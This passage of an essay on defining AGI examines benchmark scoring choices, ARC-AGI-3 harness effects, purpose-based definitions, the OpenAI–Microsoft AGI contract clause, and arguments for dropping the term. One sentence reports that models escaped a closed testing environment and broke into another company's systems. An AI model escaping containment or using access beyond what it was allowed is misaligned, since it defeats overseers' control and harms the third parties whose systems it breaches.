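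The 16 comes from a constant. To prevent what he calls numerical collapse, Fourati replaces every zero with 10⁻⁶, or one millionth. With the domain scores above, written as fractions of 1, the calculation is

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.000001 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 7.3 × 10⁻⁹,

and the tenth root is about 0.153, or 15 per cent. One extra point for working memory, which would bring the total to 58, makes it 16. The result depends heavily on the constant:

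| Value used in place of zero | Geometric mean for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 39% |
| One thousandth | 31% |
| One millionth | 15% |
| One billionth | 8% |
| One trillionth | 4% |
| Zero | 0% |

No memory test could distinguish a millionth of an educated adult's ability from a billionth, but using a billionth as the floor instead of a millionth halves the score. The score also depends on how the percentages are written. Fourati's main formula uses scores from 0 to 100, and a floor of one millionth on that scale gives about 10 per cent. His text says that the geometric mean is close to zero for both models, which describes the true value better than it describes the value in his table.

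Fourati's preferred measure is less sensitive to the constant: removing it lowers GPT-5's average over the range only from 24 to about 22 per cent. But the average depends on the range chosen. If a system has a zero score anywhere, values of p below 0 contribute nothing, so extending the range downwards lowers the average. For GPT-5 it is about 44 per cent if p runs from 0 to 1, 22 if it runs from −1 to 1, and 11 if it runs from −3 to 1. Fourati calls −1 to 1 a moderate range, which is a reasonable choice but not a finding about intelligence.

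The list of domains matters just as much. Earlier versions of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treated the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one broad ability. If we merge the two domains, GPT-5 scores 20 per cent for long-term memory, the average of 0 and 40. Its arithmetic mean over the nine remaining domains rises from 57 to 61, but its geometric mean rises from 0 to 54. We could instead keep all ten domains and apply the geometric mean within each one as well. GPT-5 scores zero on at least one part of seven domains, so its scores for all seven would drop to zero.

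Fourati supports his measure by comparing its results with those of other tests. It gives GPT-5 24 per cent, which is closer than 58 per cent to the roughly 18 per cent that GPT-5's strongest version scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests don't share a unit, and with so many benchmarks available, one is likely to come close to any given figure.

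His better argument is that mental abilities depend on each other, so a system with a severe weakness can't make up for it elsewhere. This is often true. But if poor working memory makes someone worse at reasoning, her reasoning score is already lower because of it, and a stricter average counts the same weakness twice. Human cases also count against the strictest rules. Henry Molaison, an American who lost almost all ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on intelligence tests. A geometric mean that included a zero for memory storage would give him a general intelligence score of zero. An employer might well care more about his memory loss than his test scores, but that is a reason to look at the separate scores for each ability, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

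We would have learned none of this if Hendrycks and colleagues had only called GPT-5 "about halfway to AGI". They published ten scores, which Fourati could then combine differently, and he published his constant, so readers can see how it affects the result. Both measures still involve choices, but readers can find them because the measures are exact.

### Two scores on the same day

OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 concerned the harness, the software that describes the state of a game to the model in text and passes on the model's next move. OpenAI noticed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again every time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

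OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and the software summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but neither change gave the model any information about the games.

ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, tried both approaches with GPT-6 Astra on games it doesn't publish. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's two scores were 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a "Provider Adapter" that preserved its reasoning and summarised long conversations. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

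The harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent through the adapter. On the standard harness it did better with no reasoning (35.2 per cent) than with a little (17.5 per cent), perhaps because it then had no private reasoning for the software to discard.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8 per cent.

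Changing the harness can change which model comes first. In November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. But Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness, with 81.2 per cent to GPT-6.2's 70.3.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition doesn't settle which harness to use, because it doesn't specify what the system may remember between moves. ARC Prize argues that the standard harness treats every company's model alike, and that a future AGI should be able to manage with whatever notes it decides to keep. Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that the adapter is proprietary software that OpenAI's rivals can't use.

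The objection is a good one when comparing companies, but it is less convincing when comparing a machine with a person, as ARC Prize's definition requires. The human players could remember their thinking from one move earlier, so the adapter put Astra in a position more like theirs. ARC Prize also ran a third version in which Astra could write and run code, which it used to build maze solvers and other tools. ARC Prize rightly warns against comparing those results directly with people's, because the human players had no such help.

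The human standard also needs careful interpretation. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't select for skill at puzzles. It set the standard for each level of a game at the median number of moves among the people who finished, so anyone who gave up had no effect on it. Through the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than this on 96 per cent of the levels. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. People can solve every game, as ARC Prize says, but a typical person might not.

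### After the top score

ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI. It had already said, when it launched the test, that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was one. Its test works in the opposite direction from Turing's. A machine that can't learn simple games as efficiently as people do doesn't meet ARC Prize's definition, but a machine that can may still not meet it, because the definition covers any skill that people can acquire. Those skills include calming an angry customer, which doesn't have the fixed rules and definite goals that the games have.

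A perfect score therefore shows that the test can no longer measure how far a model is from meeting the definition, much as a thermometer marked only up to 42 degrees can't measure a higher temperature. It doesn't refute the definition or show that the model meets it. While scores were low, the gap between the test and the definition hardly mattered, since a system that failed the test also failed to meet the definition.

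The test was still informative. ARC Prize had expected that even when machines solved the games, they would need many more moves than people. Astra's results showed that this was wrong, at least for games of this kind, so inefficiency at learning such games is no longer a reason to deny that Astra is an AGI.

Chollet suggested in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This turns a series of tests into something like a threshold. The threshold is hard to apply, because people might fail to think of such a task only because they lack imagination, but it keeps ordinary people as the standard.

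Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, and that it will focus on inventing new ideas. People can invent, so the subject fits ARC Prize's definition. But most people have never invented much, and a test that only gifted inventors could pass would be a poor measure of the gap between machines and everyone else. ARC Prize could find out whether ordinary people can pass by giving the test to another 500 members of the public before any model takes it.

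## Can a practical purpose justify a definition, and whose purpose counts?

People can defend a definition of AGI by saying what it is for. ARC Prize designs its puzzles to show researchers what machines still can't do, whereas an investor who has promised to pay on the day AGI arrives needs a definition that the lawyers on both sides will read the same way.

The law has long defined words to suit a practical purpose. In 1893 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables, because importers paid a tax on vegetables but not on fruit. Botanists call the tomato a fruit, but the court followed shoppers and cooks in calling it a vegetable, so the importer lost. Neither the court nor the botanists made a mistake, because a tariff has to be clear to people who trade in tomatoes, while botanists have to explain how plants reproduce.

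Sally Haslanger's philosophical method starts by asking what we want a concept for. In a 2000 paper on gender and race, she wanted these concepts to help people fight injustice, so she defined women, roughly, as people whom society subordinates because it takes them to be female. Critics objected that a powerful queen might not count as a woman under this definition. Haslanger accepted this because she wasn't trying to match every ordinary use of the word.

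A practical purpose can justify a definition only if the definition serves that purpose and the purpose is a good one.

### Four jobs for one term

Aguilera Briones distinguishes four jobs that a definition of AGI could do:

- Settling public claims. Independent judges have to reach the same verdict about a system, even if a company would pay a lot for a different one.
- Coordinating research. People who work on related problems need a shared vocabulary, and a vague one will do. Goertzel's term was vague, but it still gave his field a conference.
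- Forecasting. The definition has to connect with trends that people can measure.
- Triggering precautions. The definition has to apply early enough for people to protect themselves, so it will sometimes apply to a harmless system.

The definition of AGI used to settle claims that a system is AGI should be very different from the one used to trigger precautions. Similarly, a bank clerk reports a payment that looks suspicious, but a court needs much stronger evidence to convict someone of money laundering.

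Imagine a laboratory tests a model called Juno on 20 office projects that would each take a person about a month. Juno finishes 12 without help. The testers can't tell whether it failed the other eight because they were too hard or because its instructions were poor. They estimate a 20 per cent chance that, with better instructions, Juno could do most office jobs alone.

A strict definition of AGI requires a system to have finished at least 18 of the 20 projects in trials that outsiders have repeated, while a loose one requires at least 10. Juno is an AGI only by the loose definition.

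Now suppose that the laboratory has to lock down any AGI while it investigates, which costs $10 million. If it doesn't lock Juno down, and Juno really can do most office jobs alone, criminals will use it to do $500 million of damage. With a probability p that Juno has the ability, the expected damage is p × $500 million. Locking Juno down is worth the cost if

p > 10/500 = 0.02.

The testers' estimate is ten times that, so the loose definition serves its purpose well. It will cause many false alarms, but they are minor compared with the damage.

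An investor has also promised the laboratory $100 million if it builds an AGI. A wrong verdict either way would cost one of them $100 million, so a fair judge would say "yes" only if Juno more likely than not had the ability. The probability is only 20 per cent, but under the loose definition the investor would still have to pay, and for systems like Juno the payment would be a mistake four times in five.

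One definition could serve both purposes if everyone trusts the testers' estimates. "AGI" could mean a system that can do most office jobs alone, and the lockdown could then require a 2 per cent probability that a system is AGI, while the payment requires more than 50 per cent. But inspectors and judges usually need a rule about things they can count, such as finished projects, and the lockdown and the payment would then need different numbers.

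The loose definition also has a drawback that the calculation leaves out. A laboratory could advertise that its safety inspectors had classified Juno as an AGI, and customters might not realise that the inspectors meant only that they couldn't rule out that it was one.

### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition identifies the technology that the company wants to benefit humanity. It also determines when OpenAI must act on its commitment to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

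The definition suits OpenAI's mission better than its promise to stop competing. To keep that promise, OpenAI would have to forecast, two years ahead, how well a rival's unfinished system will do in most of the economy. Perhaps nobody will know that until companies have tried the system in many jobs, and by then it would be too late to stop competing.

The best argument for an economic definition is that it measures what most people care about. A government planning for mass unemployment needs to know whether machines can do paid work. It has much less need to know whether they learned the work efficiently or score well on memory tests.

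The main objection is that economic value isn't a cognitive property. As Aguilera Briones points out, a machine can replace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's mind, and it can match human minds at things nobody pays for. The first half of this objection doesn't really apply to the charter, which requires machines to outperform people. A self-service till may be cheaper than a good cashier, but it doesn't outperform one. The second half is stronger, because a woman who looks after her father uses much the same skills as a professional carer, but only the carer is paid.

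Another problem is that prices change. Take a small economy with accountancy worth $60 billion a year, nursing worth $25 billion and building worth $15 billion. A machine that outperforms people only at accountancy would outperform them at 60 per cent of economically valuable work, so it could count as an AGI. Competition then cuts the price of accountancy by 90 per cent, so the same work is worth $6 billion. Accountancy is now 6/46 of the total, or 13 per cent, and the machine no longer counts as an AGI, even though it is as good at accountancy as before.

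Some forecasters avoid this with a threshold that Aguilera Briones also describes. They ask whether machines could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs that existed in 2025, even if nobody has adopted the machines. Because the year is fixed, a fall in prices can't change the result, and the higher percentage makes it much harder for machines to qualify by doing the work of one profession.

A defender of the charter can also accept that economic value isn't a cognitive property. "AGI" could name a milestone in the history of work, and psychologists could study machine minds under another name. That is a good reply, but it has a price. The defender can't then infer from "this is an AGI" that a system understands what it is doing, or that it would be good at unpaid tasks, without a bridge premise. OpenAI hasn't always observed this limit. Its other definition, "generally smarter than humans",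 which it used in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, sounds like a claim about minds. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the company's mission but doesn't define AGI at all. (Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive.)

Other definitions in this family use money instead of work as the measure. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) mention a "Modern Turing Test" from a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, which a machine passes by turning $100,000 into $1 million over several months. A single trial would be a weak test, because a program that only placed fair bets until it had $1 million or nothing would pass one time in ten.

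### A definition with money attached

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The word "pre-AGI" meant that somebody had to decide when AGI had arrived. The contract later became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

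A loose definition is less of a problem in a charter than in a contract. Public reports summarised by Aguilera Briones indicate that, under its contract with Microsoft, OpenAI itself initially had the authority to decide whether it had built AGI. It could therefore have ended Microsoft's rights to its newest technology by announcing that it had built AGI, a claim nobody could easily check.

A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly made this harder. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a summary of The Information's report on it. According to that summary, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this profit condition as an addition to the requirement about valuable work, not a replacement.

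This threshold makes sense as a contract term, though not as an account of intelligence, since a company can make $100 billion by selling advertisements. Investors who would lose their rights when AGI arrived had good reason to want a guarantee that nothing would legally count as AGI until OpenAI was able to pay them in full. But the reported wording is less exact than the figure suggests, because it refers to the profits a system is able to make, which accountants can't count the way they count profits already made.

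In October 2025 the two companies changed the procedure. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A lot depended on the panel:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models for outside developers, lasted until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
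- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, even after AGI.

OpenAI stood to gain from a "yes" and Microsoft from a "no", so it was sensible to bring in outsiders. The Decoder complained that the companies didn't say who the outsiders would be or what criteria they would use, and noted that Altman himself had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI declined to give details. The secrecy may not have mattered to the two companies, which had good lawyers. But an announcement that the panel had verified AGI would have been almost useless to everyone else, because they wouldn't have known what the panel had verified.

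In a joint statement in February 2026, the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged, but they did not say what the definition was (OpenAI, 2026).

Two months later the companies changed their agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The cap is reportedly $38 billion (Mint, *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*). Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights.

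Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause no longer has any effect, which is probably right for the payments and the exclusive licence. But the announcement doesn't mention the panel or the rights to OpenAI's research methods, so the panel may still have something to decide. Aguilera Briones also warns that the published documents don't explain why the companies changed the terms.

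Whatever their reasons, a date serves this purpose better than a definition of AGI. Microsoft said it wanted "greater predictability", and a date provides that because an expert panel doesn't have to decide when 2030 ends.

Amazon's deal with OpenAI may contain a similar clause. In February 2026, while the terms were still under negotiation, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of Amazon's money would depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing an IPO. Amazon's filings, as described by GeekWire, include a "Mandatory Funding Event", which would oblige Amazon to buy its remaining shares within five business days. But the public version omits the event's definition, and Altman has denied the reported trigger, according to Mentat's *The $35 billion on five days' notice*. A secret definition may work for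 Amazon and OpenAI, but it can't settle a public argument about whether AGI exists.

### When the author has an interest

Stevenson illustrates persuasive definition with the word "cultured". People in a community call someone cultured for being widely read and knowing the arts, and they come to admire anyone the word applies to. A speaker then says that "true" culture is imaginative sensitivity, hoping to redirect the admiration to different people. Stevenson noticed that definitions of this kind often use the words "true" and "real".

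The term "AGI" inspires admiration and fear. A company may choose a less demanding definition to win admiration, while a campaigner who wants a ban may do the same to spread fear. Stevenson didn't think persuasion was always wrong, and a definition chosen for its emotional effect may still be the best one for a particular purpose.

An author's motive doesn't refute a definition, but it can be a reason for someone else to check it. A butcher who owns the only scales in a market profits when they read too high. The scales may be accurate, but the town still sends an inspector because customers can't easily check them.

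Bias in a definition of AGI is hard to detect, because an author with a stake in the result can choose a favourable definition without saying anything false. A vague one-sentence definition can easily cover 729 more exact ones. Suppose that a company's model meets 100 of them. The company can announce one of those 100 and give a decent reason for every choice in it, but someone who picked from the 729 at random would have had only a 14 per cent chance of choosing a definition that the model meets. The announcement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and it would be stronger if the company had published the definition before testing the model.

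### Scoring definitions for public use

In DAF-AGI, the "Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI", Aguilera Briones assesses definitions for one job, settling public claims. A low mark doesn't mean that a definition misdescribes intelligence. Each definition gets a mark of low, partial or high on five criteria:

- Testability. Could competent people apply the definition and agree on the result?
- Generality. Does it fix a broad range of abilities in advance, or require the system to cope with conditions that nobody prepared it for? A definition gets a low mark if people who claim to have built an AGI can choose the tasks themselves.
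- Autonomy. Does it specify whether the system must set its own goals? Either answer is acceptable, as long as there is one.
- Comparison. Does it specify a precise standard, such as a reference class?
- Stability. Can people still compare old results with new ones after a revision?

Aguilera Briones then uses the definitions to judge the claim, common from 2023 to 2025, that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The last column of the table gives the verdicts.

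| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Was it AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "emerging" |
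| Hendrycks and colleagues' profile | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the marks, which avoids arguments about how to weight them, but the table still supports a ranking of some definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues' profile and Chollet's definition do at least as well as the charter on every criterion and better on three. Anyone who accepts the marks should therefore prefer either of them to the charter for settling public claims, however they weight the criteria.

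Some of the marks are doubtful, however. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition gets a high mark for testability, but a model's total on their profile depends partly on the grader. Chollet's definition gets the same mark because of the ARC puzzles, but GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 has since turned out to depend heavily on the harness. Aguilera Briones assembled the definition with the worst marks from common phrases, and nobody had proposed it in exactly that form. METR's stricter definition belongs to the same family and would surely do better, since it specifies experts and projects that last months.

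The verdicts are also out of date. The "no" verdict under Chollet's definition relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Aguilera Briones says that the verdicts apply only to systems in the sources from 2024 and 2025, and that the framework, which one person wrote and scored, still needs independent testing.

The framework also includes an unscored audit that records who wrote a definition, who may revise it, who would gain from each verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, and whether outsiders can check or appeal that decision. Aguilera Briones keeps the audit separate from the five criteria so that a good test can't hide that a company is grading its own work.

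OpenAI wrote the definition in its charter and can change it internally. It may benefit from a finding that it has built AGI when it raises money, and from the opposite finding when it wants to avoid regulation. Nobody is responsible for certifying the result. Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed a psychological theory that was not designed to judge AI, but they decided how to adapt it to machines and graded the models themselves. ARC Prize publishes its revisions and lets outsiders compete, though it still controls the tasks.

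The audit also applies to the framework itself. Aguilera Briones admits that adopting the framework would help the author's wider research programme, and invites others to challenge the criteria.

### Whose values, and whose losses?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that nobody can define AGI without making value choices. Philosophers call intelligence a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. When we call someone generous, for example, we say that they give a lot and that this is good. Deciding what counts as intelligent behaviour therefore involves deciding which behaviour is desirable. People also want to build AGI, so defining it raises the question of what is worth building.

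Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find value judgments even in definitions that look neutral. Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models, but they left physical tasks out of their definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this "particularly mysterious", since physical tasks are no harder to test than mental ones, and they see in it a preference for the mental over the physical. They also criticize OpenAI's charter, which they think assumes that work without economic value is worth less.

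Leaving something out of a definition doesn't always mean you think less of it. The organisers of a swimming race don't think running is worthless. OpenAI could likewise reply that its definition only identifies the machines its mission is about. The charter says AGI should benefit "all of humanity", which includes a father who looks after his children at home, even though his work doesn't count towards whether a machine is an AGI.

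This reply works when the definition is only a label, but less well when it is also a target. If engineers get funding and promotion for bringing a system closer to the definition, they will work on the abilities it includes. The father may then benefit from cheaper accountancy but never get a machine that helps with what he does all day. The case for asking other people about a definition is therefore stronger when the definition directs a lot of money.

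Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to make value choices openly and with wider participation, and don't see such choices as a flaw. Aguilera Briones accepts much of this argument but gives their position a low mark for testability, because it offers no threshold that a system could pass or fail. That criticism is fair when a judge has to rule on a contract and can't answer that intelligence is contested. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues were asking who should have a say before anyone writes the contract.

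Aguilera Briones raises the same question about countries. Most governments regulate AI using definitions that companies, foreign governments and standards bodies wrote. The 19 countries in a Latin American index produce some 6.6 per cent of the world's economic output but receive only about 1.12 per cent of its investment in AI, and they have little influence over the definitions they import. Shared standards make it easier to compare systems and trade in them, so Aguilera Briones doesn't want every country to write its own. But a country needs enough expertise to examine a shared definition, object to it and refuse a revision. Leaving this to a national ministry or a favoured local company wouldn't be enough, because they have interests too.

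In Juno's case, the choice of definition depends on whose losses count. Locking the model down costs the laboratory $10 million. Suppose that strangers would suffer most of the $500 million of damage, and the laboratory would lose only $20 million. If the laboratory counts just its own losses, it will lock Juno down only if p > 10/20, or 50 per cent. The testers put p at 20 per cent, so the laboratory would prefer a definition that leaves Juno out. The strangers would want one that includes any system with a probability above 2 per cent. The two sides can agree on everything the tests showed about Juno, and they couldn't settle whose losses to count by running more tests of the same kind.

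## Would it be better to stop using the term?

The laboratory and the strangers who disagree about Juno could write their rule without mentioning AGI, for example "Lock down any model with more than a 2 per cent chance of being able to do most office jobs alone". They would still argue about the 2 per cent, but nobody could advertise a lockdown as proof that AGI had arrived. Some researchers think people should drop the term almost everywhere because no definition of it is worth defending.

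### No explosion to watch for

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in May 2025, when some commentators were calling OpenAI's model o3 an AGI. They hold that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), with which both are affiliated.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a sensible goal because nobody could mistake the explosion for anything else, and the bomb's effects on the war and world politics came quickly. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Electricity and computers took decades to spread because companies had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. If AI spreads in the same way, little will change on the day a company declares AGI, and nobody will have a reason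 to act on the announcement.

A threshold can be useful even if nothing jumps when someone crosses it. A driver's risk of crashing rises gradually with each drink, but police still need a legal limit. The limit works because officers can measure alcohol in the breath and because the reading is a good guide to the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no definition of AGI has both advantages:

- Some definitions count effects on the world, as OpenAI's charter does with its reference to "most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this would matter enormously, but say that it describes the state of the world and not the machine. For example, society won't let an AI run large medical experiments on people, so it can't do a medical researcher's job however capable it is.
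- Other definitions require a humanlike mind, with a real understanding of cause and effect. Nobody can observe this directly, and engineers keep building machines that pass the substitute tests without it. Machines may also transform the economy long before they think as people do.
- Most definitions count behaviour in controlled tests. Companies then build systems that beat the tests but may not be much use outside them.

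Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the charter goes too far. What a system can do depends partly on where it is used, but we can still say what it would do there before anyone uses it. They reply that a laboratory can't reproduce the mess of real work, so we won't know what a system can do until people use it everywhere. But we could learn a lot sooner by trying it in a random sample of jobs. If it outperformed the worker in 130 of 200 jobs, it would very probably outperform people in between 58 and 72 per cent of all jobs. Some jobs would be too dangerous to include, but not enough to make the trial pointless.

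They also distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people let the system do. The ability to prove a theorem is a capability, while permission to order materials and direct experiments is power. They conclude that people can control an AI of any capability by not giving it power. Events have weakened this conclusion. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had decided to give them that power. The incident is a reason to watch for hacking skill, which OpenAI can test for without defining AGI.

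Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster, but they concede that they could be wrong and that the consequences might then include sudden jumps. They want early warning of this, but point out that a system could be an AGI without being able to improve itself in this way, or could have this ability without being an AGI. That is true under the usual definitions, but someone could define AGI as a system that can do all the work of AI research without help. Whether building such a system would sharply change the consequences depends on whether rapid self-improvement happens, so the claim that AGI is not a milestone is partly a forecast.

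### One goal for a whole field

Other critics object to AGI as a research goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They think talk of AGI makes each trap worse.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call one trap the "illusion of consensus". Suppose five members of a funding committee vote to support "research towards AGI". Two want a machine that learns like a child, two want cheaper office work, and one wants to understand the brain. The vote is unanimous, but the members haven't agreed on a goal, so the applicant can decide what the money was for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this kind of opportunism "conceptual arbitrage".

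Vagueness can also spoil experiments. If researchers don't say in advance what "general" means, they can present almost any good result as progress towards generality, and no result counts against them. The paper lists eight things that "generality" has meant in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, success on data it hasn't seen, and performance that people find surprising. It calls putting off the choice between these meanings "generality debt", because the delay leaves researchers with more work later.

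The other traps concern who chooses the goal and why. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say the field sidelined a good idea for bad reasons when AI researchers neglected deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, for decades while industry invested heavily in programs built from hand-written rules. They also think that AGI's supporters leave out other disciplines and the people whom the technology will affect, and that they hide value judgments behind technical language. They recommend pursuing many specific goals, sharing computing power more evenly among them, and letting more people help choose the goals.

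Researchers could instead keep the goal and define it better. The paper concedes that Google DeepMind's levels avoid at least one of the traps, but it rejects this alternative for two main reasons. First, people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision for the field, and a better definition would still leave the field with only one. Second, "AGI" has acquired such strong associations that others will use it to promise paradise or threaten disaster, however carefully researchers define it.

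These are good reasons not to organise a field around AGI, but weaker reasons to stop using the word, because researchers can stop treating AGI as a goal and still use the term to describe systems. The paper's suggested unifying goal, if the field must have one, is "supporting and benefiting human beings". Hardly anyone would oppose that, but it is even less specific than AGI, so the five committee members could also vote for it and still want different things.

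### What the heads of the laboratories say

Altman has been criticizing the term "AGI" for some time. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). In an interview published the same month, he said AGI had "become a very sloppy term" (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman*). In August he told CNBC, "I think it's not a super useful term" (Sun, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Says ‘AGI’ Term Losing Relevance*). Days before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he reportedly called it, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

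Altman gave his reasons at a conference in 2025 (AI Magazine, 2025). He said that the same person will often define AGI in different ways, and that the year someone declares it matters far less than the "shockingly smooth exponential" of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that no single date is important, even though they expect AI to take decades to transform businesses and Altman expects it to take a few years. The case against a threshold therefore doesn't depend on scepticism about AI.

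Brockman's position at the Astra launch was odder. According to The New Stack's report of the briefing, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He also pointed out that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Fortune (2026) reports that he told reporters AGI had arrived in bits and pieces, not in one big moment as he had once predicted. That is a good reason not to announce a date, but he still welcomed everybody to the AGI era. OpenAI's launch page was more careful and, as Goldstuck notes in *AI is now superior to humans*, didn't say that Astra was an AGI.

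Siegler thinks the term is a marketing term and that Brockman used it as one, and he complains that the announcement made it seem the world would change overnight. A company that calls the term meaningless and then uses it in a launch gets the publicity without having to defend a definition.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has avoided the problem more consistently. He prefers "powerful AI", which Narayanan and Kapoor say he uses to make his predictions more precise. He explains it with a list that includes proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels, and taking actions on the internet. The list is more informative than "AGI", but Narayanan and Kapoor object that it mixes capability with power, and readers will disagree about which novels are extremely good.

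### When will AI do most remote work?

A woman who processes insurance claims from home might want to know when AI will do most remote work. There are several ways to answer her without relying on a single definition of AGI.

One alternative to using the term is to name the specific capabilities. As an invented example, suppose there are only four kinds of remote job, and machines take over each kind in a single step.

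| Job | Share of remote hours | AI could do it | AI does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 40% | 2027 | 2029 |
| Bookkeeping | 25% | 2028 | 2034 |
| Programming | 20% | 2029 | 2030 |
| Design | 15% | 2033 | 2037 |

AI could do most remote work from 2028, when support and bookkeeping together make up 65 per cent of the hours. It actually does most of it from 2030, because programmers adopt AI faster than bookkeepers. She can answer her question from the table, and anyone who disagrees can say which number is wrong. The table also shows that she should care most about her own line of work, which isn't on the list. The main weakness of this method is that a list of capabilities is a guide only to the jobs on it, unless there is evidence that success at those jobs predicts success at others.

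Another approach is to keep the term but number its senses. An article on Mondaq, written by a chief executive who also researches AGI, distinguishes four and gives a separate verdict on each:

- AGI 1 is the ability to reason and synthesise knowledge, which AI already has.
- AGI 2 is the ability to act in the world and get results. AI is making progress but has a long way to go.
- AGI 3 is inner experience, such as consciousness, which AI only mimics.
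- AGI 4 is social, cultural and moral behaviour, which is "not even on the agenda".

This is much clearer than a single verdict, and it makes equivocation easier to catch. But it doesn't help the claims processor. According to the article, AGI 1 has arrived, and she still has a job. AGI 2 sounds closer to what she means, but it includes robotics, which remote work doesn't need. If she spends half her day calming people whose houses have flooded, she may also want to know about part of AGI 4.

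The numbers also suggest an order, and the article says that each sense is a higher target than the one before. But it's hard to see why a machine would have to be conscious before it could behave well towards a customer. Chalmers's subscripts, which gave Nadia and Tom AGI-1 and AGI-2, avoid this problem because they only label what two people happen to mean. People also tend to drop the numbers. The Mondaq article says that we have entered "the AGI 1 era", and a hurried editor could easily leave out the 1.

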